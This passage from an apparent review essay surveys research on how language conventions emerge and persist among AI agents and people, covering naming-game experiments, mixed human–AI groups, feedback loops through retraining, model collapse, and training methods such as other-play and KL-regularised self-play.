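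This makes some conventions much harder to overturn than others. Ashery and colleagues started groups on one of two letters and introduced agents committed to the other. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. In Llama 3 groups, the smallest minority that overturned the convention was 2%, or one agent in a group of 48. Llama 2 groups needed 67%, which is a majority. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures fell between those two.

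Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that these results don't show conventions emerging, because models that have read about the well-known naming game may be reproducing the published outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the strength and direction of the bias differ between models, which is hard to explain by memorised text alone. This is persuasive about which letter wins, but less so about whether the agents would reach a consensus without having read about the game, since every model could have learned from its training text that players converge.

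In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 open models, again with 24 agents and ten names. Ten of the models usually formed a convention. When every agent saw the names in the same order, they agreed after very little interaction. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Seven of the eight models tested this way still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth agreed in only two runs out of three. The agents therefore adjust to each other, but their similar starting preferences also help them agree.

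These are the minorities that overturned a convention in the two studies. Bin Tareaf tested nothing above 40% and counted a minority as successful if it won in at least half of the runs:

| Model | Study | Committed minority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (weaker letter) | Ashery and colleagues | None |
| Llama 3 70B (weaker letter) | Ashery and colleagues | 2% |
| Llama 2 70B (stronger letter) | Ashery and colleagues | 67% |
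| Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B | Bin Tareaf | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B | Bin Tareaf | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3 mini | Bin Tareaf | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B | Bin Tareaf | More than 40% |

Language models have no single threshold. Even within one model, the threshold depends on which convention is in place and which one challenges it. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for one pair of names, a version of DeepSeek-R1 had a threshold of 3% for a switch in one direction and over 63% in the other.

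Group size also matters. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) finds that interaction can strengthen, create or reverse a model's preference, and that the outcome becomes predictable above a certain group size. This threshold ranges from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above it the agents' agreement is no longer a norm, because repeated runs can't produce a different outcome. This is a reasonable objection to calling the result a convention, because the group would never have settled on another letter, even though one would have served just as well.

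The most useful finding for human language is that a model can consistently favor one option even if no test of its first answer reveals this. If people let groups of agents choose between two equally good words, every group may settle on the same one.

### People and agents in one group

Experiments with only people or only models can't show who gives way when the two mix. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, put people and AI agents together in groups of 24. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open Alibaba model that can interpret pictures. Everyone saw the same tangram for 40 rounds. In each round, the program paired players at random, each player wrote one sentence describing the figure, and partners earned more the more similar their sentences were. The people were students and others from Chinese universities, and they wrote in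 English. They knew that some partners might be AI agents but not which ones.

The researchers measured consensus by how similar the final descriptions were across the whole group, with 1 meaning identical:

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Similarity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

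With three agents, the group agreed slightly better than people did without agents. The agents seemed to move towards the people's wording more than the reverse, though three agents are too few to be sure. When agents made up a third or more of the group, people moved more than agents did, and agreement was poor until agents formed a large majority. The group with three agents used words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical", much as GPT-5 did in the picture games. The people in the group with 18 agents were also less satisfied with the final description.

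Each row is a single group. The players in a group influenced one another, so the statistical tests, which treat players as separate cases, make the differences look more certain than they are. The dip at one third is the best-supported result, because two further groups with the same share of agents and the same model also agreed poorly. The recovery at 75% is less impressive than it looks, because with 18 agents, 153 of the 276 possible pairs consist of two agents, and the agents' descriptions were already similar before the game began. The score would be fairly high even if the six people had agreed with nobody.

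The two further groups tested something close to the stubborn and mirroring chatbots in the payoff calculation. When the agents had instructions to keep their own wording, agreement fell by another 10%, but their influence on the content of the final descriptions rose relative to their influence on the wording. When they had instructions to imitate their partners, agreement stayed about the same and their influence on content fell. So people keep more control over the convention when the model yields, as the calculation suggests. But the calculation doesn't account for a stubborn model gaining influence partly by preventing agreement.

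People also resisted descriptions they believed an AI agent had written. When shown some of their exchanges afterwards, they were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt these descriptions than others. This reluctance disappeared in the group with 18 agents, but that result is based on only six people.

The experiment tested how a convention forms. No published experiment seems to have tested whether AI agents can overturn a convention that a group of people has already settled on. Such an experiment would be the closest counterpart to Centola and colleagues' study.

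### One source that reaches everyone

Players in these games meet one partner at a time, while a popular chatbot talks to a large part of the population at once. Yakura and colleagues illustrate the difference with a voter model of 2,000 simulated speakers, each linked to about six others, mostly nearby. At the start, 10% of the speakers prefer a certain word. At each step, a random speaker copies the preference of a random neighbour. Once in 200 steps, the speaker instead chooses afresh, with a 10% chance of picking that word.

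After 100 generations, the researchers add a hub that always uses the word and is linked to 0.5%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the speakers. For comparison, they run the same model with a speaker who also always uses the word but has only the usual six links. The hub raises the word's use much further, including among speakers with no link to it, who pick the word up from others.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. A speaker linked to the hub has seven neighbours, so one copy in seven comes from the hub. If the hub reaches a share *f* of speakers, about *f*/7 of the population copies it in each generation. Use of the word, *x*, stops rising when the speakers won over by the hub balance those lost through fresh choices:

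(*f*/7)(1 − *x*) = 0.005(*x* − 0.1)

When *f* is 0.5%, *x* settles at about 21%. When *f* is 10%, it settles at about 77%, even though nine in ten speakers never meet the hub. The simulation should produce somewhat lower figures, because the hub's contacts adopt the word first and then have nothing more to learn from the hub.

The model shows how a word could reach people who never use a chatbot, but it can't produce lock-in because its speakers gain nothing by matching each other. If the hub stops speaking, copying alone would keep the word's average use the same, but speakers' fresh choices would pull it back towards 10%. About half of the remaining increase would disappear every 140 generations. The rise and fall of "delve" in podcasts looks more like this pattern than like a self-sustaining convention.

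The outcome would be different if people benefited from matching each other. Suppose a chatbot had taken a quarter of everyone's turns in Centola and colleagues' game and always used the new name. Players would have encountered that name as often as they did with a 25% committed minority, so the group would probably have adopted it. Players would then have been matching each other on the new name, so removing the chatbot would not have undone the change.

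The structure of a community can slow the spread of a convention. Baronchelli describes experiments with up to 96 people in which groups that mixed freely agreed on one name, while people who met only their neighbours formed clusters that used different names. Separate professions and regions may keep their own wording for the same reason. A chatbot that serves all of them links groups that rarely talk to each other.

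### Whether early accidents last

Economists have studied the same problem in technology. They call it path dependence, which means that even trivial early events can determine a later outcome. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur modelled people who arrive one at a time and choose between two technologies, A and B. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

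Suppose people choose between two technologies, A and B. Each person values the one they naturally prefer by 5 points more, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 point to its value. While A and B have similar numbers of users, everyone follows their own preference. But if B happens to get six users ahead, people who prefer A choose B as well, and so does everyone after them. On average, one technology gains such a lead after 36 arrivals. The order of arrival decides which one wins, and if B wins, nobody finds out whether A would have been better in the long run.

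Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) supplied the famous example of lock-in. The QWERTY keyboard layout dates from early typewriters. David argued that the later Dvorak layout was faster, but that QWERTY survived for three reasons: typists' skills had to match employers' machines, each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, and typists couldn't easily retrain.

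In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed QWERTY as an example of lock-in. The main evidence for the Dvorak layout was a poorly designed wartime US Navy study, and August Dvorak, the layout's inventor, may have been involved in it. A more careful test for the US government in 1956 found that retraining typists on Dvorak had no advantage over giving them more practice on QWERTY.

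They also argued more generally that if a better standard is worth more than the cost of changing to it, somebody can usually make money by organising the change, for instance by selling the new keyboards and paying for the training. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they therefore counted lock-in as a real economic failure only if people could have known about a better option and moved to it at a worthwhile cost. A choice that merely persists, or that turned out badly for reasons nobody could foresee, doesn't qualify. They argued that real failures of this kind are rare.

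Most AI-favoured words fail this test. Nobody has shown that "explore" is enough better than "delve" to justify an organised effort to switch. But Liebowitz and Margolis's general argument is weaker for language than for keyboards, because nobody can own a better word and charge people for using it. Publishers and style guides can coordinate a change to some extent. AI developers can do more, since they can alter a model's wording for all its users at once. They can therefore release people from a convention as well as impose one, but they have no obvious financial reason to release them.

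### What makes wording costly to leave

David's conditions help distinguish the parts of language that could become locked in from those that probably won't. Ordinary vocabulary doesn't meet them well, because people can learn a synonym with almost no effort and use both the old word and the new one indefinitely. The naming game also depends on this flexibility, since an agent can only move from A to B by knowing both for a while.

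Spelling and grammar are harder to change because they affect everything a person writes. A new spelling of one word is easy to learn, but a reformed system would make existing books look odd and require teachers to retrain. Whole languages, such as Welsh in Lewis's example, are even harder to change.

Conventions are also harder to change when machines rely on the wording. If a hospital's records use one name for a condition, a search for another name may find nothing, even though every doctor knows both. The value of a mismatch is close to one for the people but close to zero for the computer. Changing the name means converting old records and every program that reads them, and whoever does it first gets little benefit until others follow. Brennan's speech interfaces had the same problem. Language models reduce it because they can usually tell that two names mean the same thing.

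Readers' judgements can discourage writers from abandoning a convention even when the alternative would be perfectly understood. A researcher whose reviewers expect a certain style may have a paper rejected for plain wording. This pressure can disappear as quickly as it arose if reviewers change their minds, but no single author can bring that about. People also have to notice a convention before they can decide to abandon it, and hardly anyone in the "sofa" and "couch" experiment did.

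A model's wording probably has the best chance of becoming locked in when it names something new. People have no older word to return to, and the first name to spread has the kind of early lead that Arthur described. Baronchelli's example is "spam", which people settled on within a few decades of junk email appearing. If thousands of people ask the same model what to call a new technique or product feature, many may get the same answer. The name could then enter software, manuals and contracts before anyone has compared it with an alternative.

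## How training on AI-influenced language could fix a convention in place

Language models learn from text that people wrote, people pick up some of the models' wording, and developers train later models on what those people write. This loop could make a phrase more common with each new model, and the phrase might stay common after the original cause of its spread is gone.

There is some evidence for each step, but nobody has traced a single word through the whole cycle. Developers take much of their training text from the web, where Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The ratings used in post-training may carry AI wording too, since *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) cites research showing that AI-generated material has got into crowdworkers' annotations. Anderson and colleagues address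 the step from models to people, suggesting that mistakes in training a model may ultimately change how people use language.

A shorter loop can run inside a single company. OpenAI says its models' habit of mentioning goblins spread partly because developers reused the models' answers as training examples. Some of those answers were ones the playfulness reward had favoured, so training on them strengthened the habit. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

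### What a chain of learners passes on

People learn a language from others who learned it the same way, a process linguists call iterated learning. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out mathematically where this process leads. Each learner in their model starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possible language before hearing anything. The prior stands for whatever makes some languages easier to learn than others, including general limits such as memory.

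Suppose there are two words for the same thing, A and B. Each learner hears the previous learner use a word once, decides which word is the right one, and then speaks to the next learner. Speakers say the wrong word by mistake 5% of the time. All the learners lean slightly towards A, with a prior of 60%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is right for a learner who has just heard A is

(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.97

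For a learner who has just heard B, it is 0.07. Griffiths and Kalish assume that learners choose at random with these probabilities. Once the speakers' mistakes are included, a learner ends up with A 92% of the time if the previous learner used A, and 12% of the time if the previous learner used B. So if a share *x* of many such chains currently use A, the share after one more learner is

0.92*x* + 0.12(1 − *x*)

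If every chain starts with B, 12% use A after one step, over half do after ten, and the share settles at 60%. If every chain starts with A, the share falls to 60%. The final share equals the learners' prior, whichever word the chains start with. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the same holds for any number of languages and any amount of data. The starting word loses its influence because it enters the chain only once, while the bias acts again with each learner.

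This is close to the opposite of lock-in, because the chain forgets its history. What persists is the learners' bias.

The result requires learners to share the same prior and choose at random as described. If they always pick the most probable language, the outcome also depends on how much they hear. The chain must also be able to get from any language to any other. If speakers never made mistakes and learners always copied what they heard, the first word would last for ever.

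The outcome also depends on how many people each learner listens to. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, let each learner hear three words, which could come from three different people, and kept the 60% prior and the 5% error rate. Word A now took over almost completely if at least 44.65% of the population used it at the start. Otherwise B did, even though every learner leaned towards A. Initial usage affects the outcome again when learners have several teachers, because a learner who hears a mixture and has to choose one word will usually choose the more common one. Smith's learners could not keep both words, whereas people keep both "couch" and "sofa".

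### When a model joins the chain

A model that learns from people's text and writes text that people read is another learner in the chain, with its own biases. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* uses iterated learning to describe algorithms whose output changes the behaviour they later learn from. Griffiths and Kalish's theorem doesn't cover a chain of learners with different priors, but the two-word example is easy to extend to one. Suppose people have no preference between A and B, models have a prior of 80% for A, and a person and a model take turns. In the long run, the models use A 70% of the time and the people use it 66% of the time, a preference they acquired entirely from the models.

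Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested a chain made up only of models. They trained Llama 2 7B on 50,000 passages, had it write 50,000 more, trained a fresh copy on those, and repeated this for ten generations. They did the same with Mistral 7B. In the Llama chain, the rarest quarter of sentence patterns kept 32% of their original variety, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Cleft sentences ("it was Anna who called") and rhetorical questions disappeared early. Irregular verb forms fell by 42.7%. Rare ones such as "wrung" became regular ("wringed") by the third generation, while "went" mostly survived.

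The starting text had little effect on the final result by one measure. Guo and colleagues ran one Llama chain from ordinary text and another from artificial text with completely regular grammar, and measured how closely similarity in sentence structure tracked similarity in meaning. Over ten generations, the score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 in the first chain and from 0.52 to 0.33 in the second. This fits the idea that a chain converges on its learners' biases.

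Selection slowed these changes. When a larger model scored the passages on whether a reader could recover their content, and only the top 70% went on to the next generation, irregular verbs fell by 15.3% instead of 42.7%. Keeping a random 70% did not preserve the link between structure and meaning. So filtering for text that still communicates can help a chain of models preserve more of a language. But the experiment used small models from 2023 and no human participants. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also warns that neural networks aren't exact Bayesian learners, so a chain of them may lose information instead of settling at a prior.

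### One AI and its users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models the loop directly, though for beliefs rather than words. One AI and *N* − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each user takes a new measurement, with some random error, and averages all their own measurements to get a private estimate. Each user mixes this estimate with the AI's answer to form a combined belief, and the AI forms its own belief from the users' combined beliefs.

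Each belief has a confidence level, which can be thought of as the number of measurements behind it. The AI multiplies each user's confidence by a trust weight *λ*₁, and the users multiply the AI's by *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's confidence in full, and a weight of 0 means ignoring it.

The trouble is that users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already contains their own earlier beliefs. Suppose each user's belief is worth 10 measurements. The AI counts each as 10*λ*₁, which makes 10(*N* − 1)*λ*₁ in total. Each user then adds *λ*₂ times that amount to their own evidence. One trip to the AI and back has multiplied the old evidence by

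(*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂

If this is below 1, the repeated evidence fades, and new measurements bring everyone to the right answer. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence grows exponentially, while each user still adds only one real measurement per round. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the true value. At exactly 1, the group still converges on the true value but is overconfident along the way.

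With *N* = 101, the condition is 100*λ*₁*λ*₂ > 1. If the two weights are equal, they only have to exceed 0.1, so the users and the AI could discount each other by almost 90% and still get stuck. At 0.2 each, every round trip multiplies the old evidence by 4. After 20 rounds, each user is about as confident as if they had taken a million measurements, although the whole group has taken only about 2,000. One more measurement hardly changes their belief, so the group's errors from the first few rounds remain in it.

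The theorem makes sense if it refers to the combined belief, which is the quantity used in the appendix proof. As printed, it seems to mean that the private estimate misses the true value, which can't be right because the average of someone's own measurements approaches the true value whatever the AI does.

The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because "false" here means anything other than exactly right. The errors of 100 users partly cancel out, so the group might be confidently wrong by only a very small amount. The condition is also probably harder to meet in a large population than it looks. With a million users, the weights would only have to exceed about 0.001, but Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the AI averages its users, so that *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), the condition becomes *λ*₂ > 1 however many users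 there are, which means users would have to trust the AI's answer more than its stated confidence warrants. The result therefore depends heavily on whether an AI adds up its users' confidence or averages it, and it isn't obvious which is closer to real training.

### A simulation and a year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", another copy of the model, which could see the group's opinions. On all four topics the agents' opinions converged towards one end of the scale. On one topic, opinions were split at the start but tightly bunched after 200 rounds.

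The agents' instructions explain some of this. The instructions described the authority as an expert, required the agents to take an unambiguous stance, and barred them from calling the issue complex. That makes extreme opinions more likely with or without a feedback loop. The agents also received no new evidence, so the simulation couldn't test whether a group would ignore it.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Blevins used to study accommodation. They extracted the concepts that users mentioned and kept the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion. They measured the diversity of these concepts by how far apart two randomly chosen ones were in a tree that grouped similar concepts together. If the loop narrows people's ideas, this diversity should fall over time.

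The diversity of moral and political concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. When Qiu and colleagues counted all concepts, diversity fell for both models. Part of the difference may come from people choosing different models for different tasks, but they don't think this accounts for the gap in moral and political concepts.

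Their second test was more successful. If new versions of a model pass on what earlier users wrote, the trend in diversity should turn downwards when a new version arrives. On the main measure, it turned downwards at all three version changes studied. On other measures, most results for the last GPT-3.5 update were not significant, and one pointed upwards. Among the heaviest users, diversity fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of those falls were significant.

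These results are suggestive at best. A new version can change what people use a chatbot for in many ways unrelated to its training data, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. They also measured which subjects people raised, and two users can discuss the same subject in quite different words.

### From beliefs to words

A word has no correct frequency, so the worst outcome in Qiu and colleagues' model, a group converging on a falsehood, can't occur. But the model's safeguard is also missing. When trust is low, the model's users are brought back to the truth by their own measurements, but no measurement will return a word to the rate at which people used it in 2021.

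When models train on AI-influenced text, people can double count evidence of how a word is used. Someone who keeps seeing "meticulous" in a chatbot's answers may take this as a sign of how people in their field write, but the model may have learned it from authors who got it from an earlier model. The reader can therefore be wrong about what colleagues expect. Unlike a false belief about a temperature, this belief can become true if enough people act on it, because colleagues will then come to expect the word.

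An invented example shows how retraining could keep a word in use. People use the word 2 times per 10,000 words, and post-training makes each model use it twice as often as its training text does. The first model learns only from people, so its rate is 4. After that, a third of the training text comes from the previous model. If people don't change and the last model's rate was *m*, the next model's rate is

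2 × (⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × *m*)

The second model uses the word 5.3 times, the third 6.2 times, and later ones approach 8. Retraining has doubled the word's rate from the first model to the later ones without changing how people speak.

Developers then remove the preference, so new models merely match their training text. If people still use the word 2 times, the next three models use it 4, 2.7 and 2.2 times, and the problem soon disappears.

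But suppose that people have moved to 3 by this time, and that with each new model they close a tenth of the gap between their own rate and the current model's. Their rate keeps rising while the models' rate falls, and the two meet at about 3.65. Although nothing favours the word any longer, it stays over 80% more common than it was originally. The models learn that rate from people's text, and people see the same rate in the models' text, so neither changes.

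Such a word would pass the first half of the test of lock-in, since it would have outlasted its source. It would fail the second half if people could drop it without losing anything. Qiu and colleagues' model doesn't include such a loss either, because its users gain nothing by agreeing with one another. The loss would have to come from giving up the benefits of using the same words as others, which make a population slow to switch.

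The example also assumes that people feel no pull towards their old habits. Even a slight pull would eventually return the word to 2. The decline of "delve" in podcasts suggests that such a pull exists, at least for words that people have noticed.

### Model collapse

Researchers worried about training models on other models' output before they worried that this could fix conventions in place. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model, on Wikipedia articles. They had it write a replacement for the whole training set, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The later models performed worse. They wrote more of the text that the original model was likely to produce, but also text that it would never have produced. The researchers called this "model collapse". In a second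 experiment, they also gave every generation a random 10% of the original text, and performance fell only slightly.

Their simplest mathematical case applies directly to conventions such as the choice between synonyms. Each model reproduces the share of each synonym in its training text perfectly, but that text is only a finite sample of the previous model's output. Chance therefore changes the shares a little in each generation, and a synonym that is missing from one sample can never return. Eventually only one synonym is left, and each synonym's chance of being that one equals its original share, as in the voter model.

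For common words this process is too slow to matter. With two equally common synonyms and 1,000 examples in each generation, one of them takes about 1,400 generations on average to disappear, and the time grows in proportion to the number of examples. If a common synonym does die out through retraining, the likely cause is a bias in the models rather than chance. Rare wording is much more easily lost, since an expression that would be expected to appear once in the sample has a 37% chance of not appearing at all.

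Later work made collapse look less inevitable. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), models that learn only from generated text are bound to collapse, but a high enough proportion of real data keeps them stable. Guo and colleagues cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which adding generated text to the existing human text, instead of replacing it, prevented collapse. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic setup in which each of six stages includes a fixed amount of new human text, whose share of the total falls from 100% to about 15%. In the theoretical model in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, generations of learners even settle on well-structured data, though the networks are much simpler than language models.

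*Context Collapse* (2026), however, describes a proof that as little as 0.1% of generated data can stop a model from improving. This may not conflict with the more hopeful findings, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Researchers use "collapse" for both outcomes, and Guo and colleagues cite a review that found eight definitions of the term.

Mixing human text into the training data protects a model from earlier models' conventions only if people haven't adopted those conventions themselves, a problem these studies don't address. In the invented example, two-thirds of the training text always came from people, and the word still never went back to its old rate. Kouwenhoven and colleagues interpret collapse as language slowly changing to suit models instead of people. A mild version of that could happen without any visible loss of quality, since a model that uses "showcase"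 a little too often works as well as one that doesn't.

### What can interrupt the loop

Developers can choose what a model learns from. *Context Collapse* lists filtering by origin as one option, which means identifying AI-generated text and leaving it out. This would remove the text that models wrote, but not the words that people have adopted from them. Text from before ChatGPT contains neither, but a model trained only on it wouldn't learn the names of anything newer.

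Competing models can weaken the loop if they tend to use different words, because people then hear a mixture. But every developer that trains on the web also trains on its rivals' output, which could make the models more alike. In Smith's simulations, one language took over whenever learners heard from two or more people. Real models and their users can keep several synonyms, so the pressure to settle on one word should be weaker.

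Deliberate retuning has done the most so far to interrupt this process. Later OpenAI models presumably learned from some of the text that people published while "delve" was at its peak. On its own, that text should have made the models use the word more, but Yakura and colleagues found that the preference for it weakened with each newer model. Whatever OpenAI changed in training outweighed the extra examples.

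However, developers have to notice a habit before they can retune a model to correct it. OpenAI began investigating its models' verbal tics because users complained. By the time a developer noticed a less conspicuous word, the people writing the training text might be using it as often as the model.

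## How systems can be trained to adopt human conventions

Retuning can remove a habit from a model, but it doesn't teach the model which convention people already use. Rewarding a model for being understood may not teach it that convention either, because its training partners can learn to understand signals that people don't.

### Why success is not enough

Suppose two programs have to tell each other whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and the only signals they have are A and B. They can use A for cat and B for dog, or the reverse, and either code works perfectly. Developers often train programs for such tasks by self-play, in which a program practises with copies of itself. The copies learn together, so they soon settle on one code and stop making mistakes. But both codes earn the same reward, so a program trained separately has a 50% chance of settling on the other one. If it does,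 the two programs will misunderstand each other every time. A person who already uses one of the codes runs the same risk with either program.

Self-play works very well in chess. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that when one player's gain is the other's loss, self-play leads to a strategy that holds up against any opponent. Self-play carries no such guarantee when players have to cooperate. For example, they note that an agent that learned to communicate by self-play from scratch would almost certainly not end up using English.

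A model that starts with English can still drift away from human language. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) collected 5,808 typed negotiations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that each valued differently. They trained a model to imitate these conversations, then had it negotiate with a second copy and rewarded it for the points it won. When they updated both copies, the pair drifted away from human language. One message included "balls have zero to me to me to me to me to", which the linguistics blog Language Log used as the title of a post.

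To limit the drift, Lewis and colleagues stopped updating the second copy, so it kept negotiating in roughly human English. They also gave the first copy one update on the human conversations after every four that rewarded it for winning points. The resulting model could negotiate with people, few of whom seemed to realise it was a machine, but its tactics suited its practice partner better than they suited people. On average, it beat the frozen copy by 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to people by 5.0 to 4.3. Only 67% of its negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 77% for the model that had only learned to imitate.

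### Adding examples to self-play

A few examples of what people do can be enough to choose between codes. For the program in the first example, self-play rules out every code except the two that work. Seeing someone say A for a cat rules out one of those, so the program can also work out what to call a dog. A program that only imitated people would learn nothing about what to call a dog from the same observation.

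Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, turned this idea into a training method. The program tries to maximise

expected reward in self-play + *λ* Σ ln *π*(*a* | *s*)

The sum runs over the observed examples. In each one, *s* is the situation, *a* is what the member of the community did, and *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the program would do the same. The logarithm is zero if the program is certain to do the same, and becomes more negative as the probability falls. The weight *λ* sets how much the examples count.

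They tested the method in a traffic simulation with ten cars, which gained a point for reaching a destination and lost five for hitting another car. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations of an existing group, two for each driver, were enough for a newcomer to learn which side to drive on, but far too few for it to learn to drive by imitation.

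In a second test, a speaker program was given one of three landmarks as the goal and had 20 symbols for directing a listener program to it. With one symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, so programs that had trained separately could hardly communicate. Imitation was enough to teach a new speaker the code, because it had only three symbols to learn. A new listener also had to learn how to reach the landmark. Imitation alone failed badly at this, but self-play with a fairly small number of examples succeeded.

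Examples can also lead a program to a better convention that it would not have found by itself. In a third game, two players could collect plants for one point each or catch a stag together for five points each. Programs trained only by self-play never learned to hunt together, since a player who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. They often did learn to when their training also included a moderate number of examples from players who hunted.

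In these tests, each community consisted of other programs that already followed one stable convention. People's usage is less consistent. If half the examples use "school" and half use "college", a program can't learn from them which word to use.

### Penalising distance from human behaviour

A second method gives the program a complete model of how people behave and charges it for departing from that model. Bakhtin and colleagues built on an approach in which each player tries to maximise

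*U*(*π*) = E[reward] − *λ* *D*(*π* ‖ *τ*)

Here *π* is the player's policy, meaning the probability it gives to each possible action, and E[reward] is the average reward it can expect from that policy, given what the others do. The human policy *τ* comes from a program trained to imitate records of human play. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far *π* is from *τ*:

*D*(*π* ‖ *τ*) = Σ *π*(*a*) ln [*π*(*a*) / *τ*(*a*)]

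The sum runs over all possible actions. The weight *λ* sets the price of being different.

Suppose people use A for a cat 90% of the time and B 10% of the time. The divergence is 0 for a program that does the same, ln(1/0.9) (about 0.11) for one that always uses A, and ln(1/0.1) (about 2.30) for one that always uses B. If the rewards are fixed, the best policy multiplies the human probability of each signal by exp(reward/*λ*), then rescales the results to add up to 1. When the signals earn the same reward, the program uses them exactly as often as people do. If B earns 0.2 more, the program uses B 12% of the time when *λ* is 1, 45% when it is 0.1, and almost always when it is 0.02. So the penalty keeps the program on the human code when another is equally good, but lets it switch to a sufficiently better one.

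The value of *λ* matters less when human behaviour is already good. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) applied the penalty to programs that plan ahead in chess and Go. These programs predicted human moves better than programs trained only to imitate, and won more than 85% of their games against those imitation-only programs.

Bakhtin and colleagues combined the penalty with self-play to train Diplodocus, a program for the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory but can hardly win without supporting one another's moves. Diplodocus played a version in which players can't talk, so they have to infer one another's intentions from their moves. The researchers modeled the other players as staying fairly close to the human policy, but let Diplodocus depart from it much more. Diplodocus could therefore respond to human conventions without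 copying everything people do.

The researchers entered two versions in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, with one program and six people in each game. Both versions had higher average scores than anyone who played more than two games. DORA, a program trained by self-play without human data, came 32nd of the 43 players with at least five games. The margins of error were large, and Diplomacy rewards outwitting people as well as cooperating with them, so the ranking doesn't measure only how well players follow conventions. But the explanation is also supported by a separate measurement, in which a program that started from human play and then trained without the penalty became steadily worse at predicting human moves, much as the Facebook negotiation programs drifted away from English.

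### Other-play

Both methods need records of what people do. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, looked for a way to avoid private codes without such records. In their simplest example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but two programs that trained separately will choose the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average reward of 0.11. If both choose the tenth lever, they get 0.9 every time.

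Other-play finds the odd lever by relabelling the game for one of the two partners. The program looks for the policy that maximises

E[*J*(*π*₁, *φ*(*π*₂))]

where *J* is the expected reward of two partners' policies and *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that pay the same. A policy that depends on an arbitrary choice of label usually fails when the partner's labels change, so training steers away from it.

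Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They can give a limited number of hints about colour or number, and together they try to play the cards in order for a maximum of 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so the researchers shuffled them separately for each partner. They then paired programs from separate training runs:

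| Training | With its own training partner | With a partner from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and an extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play, an extra task and other-play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The extra task was to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard, which encouraged programs to rely on what they knew about the cards. Without either addition, one program might hint at a colour to mean "discard your first card" while its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

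Twenty members of a board game club played one game with the best other-play program and one with a leading self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. According to Hu and colleagues, a program trained with other-play doesn't play like an experienced person, but people find its hints easy to understand.

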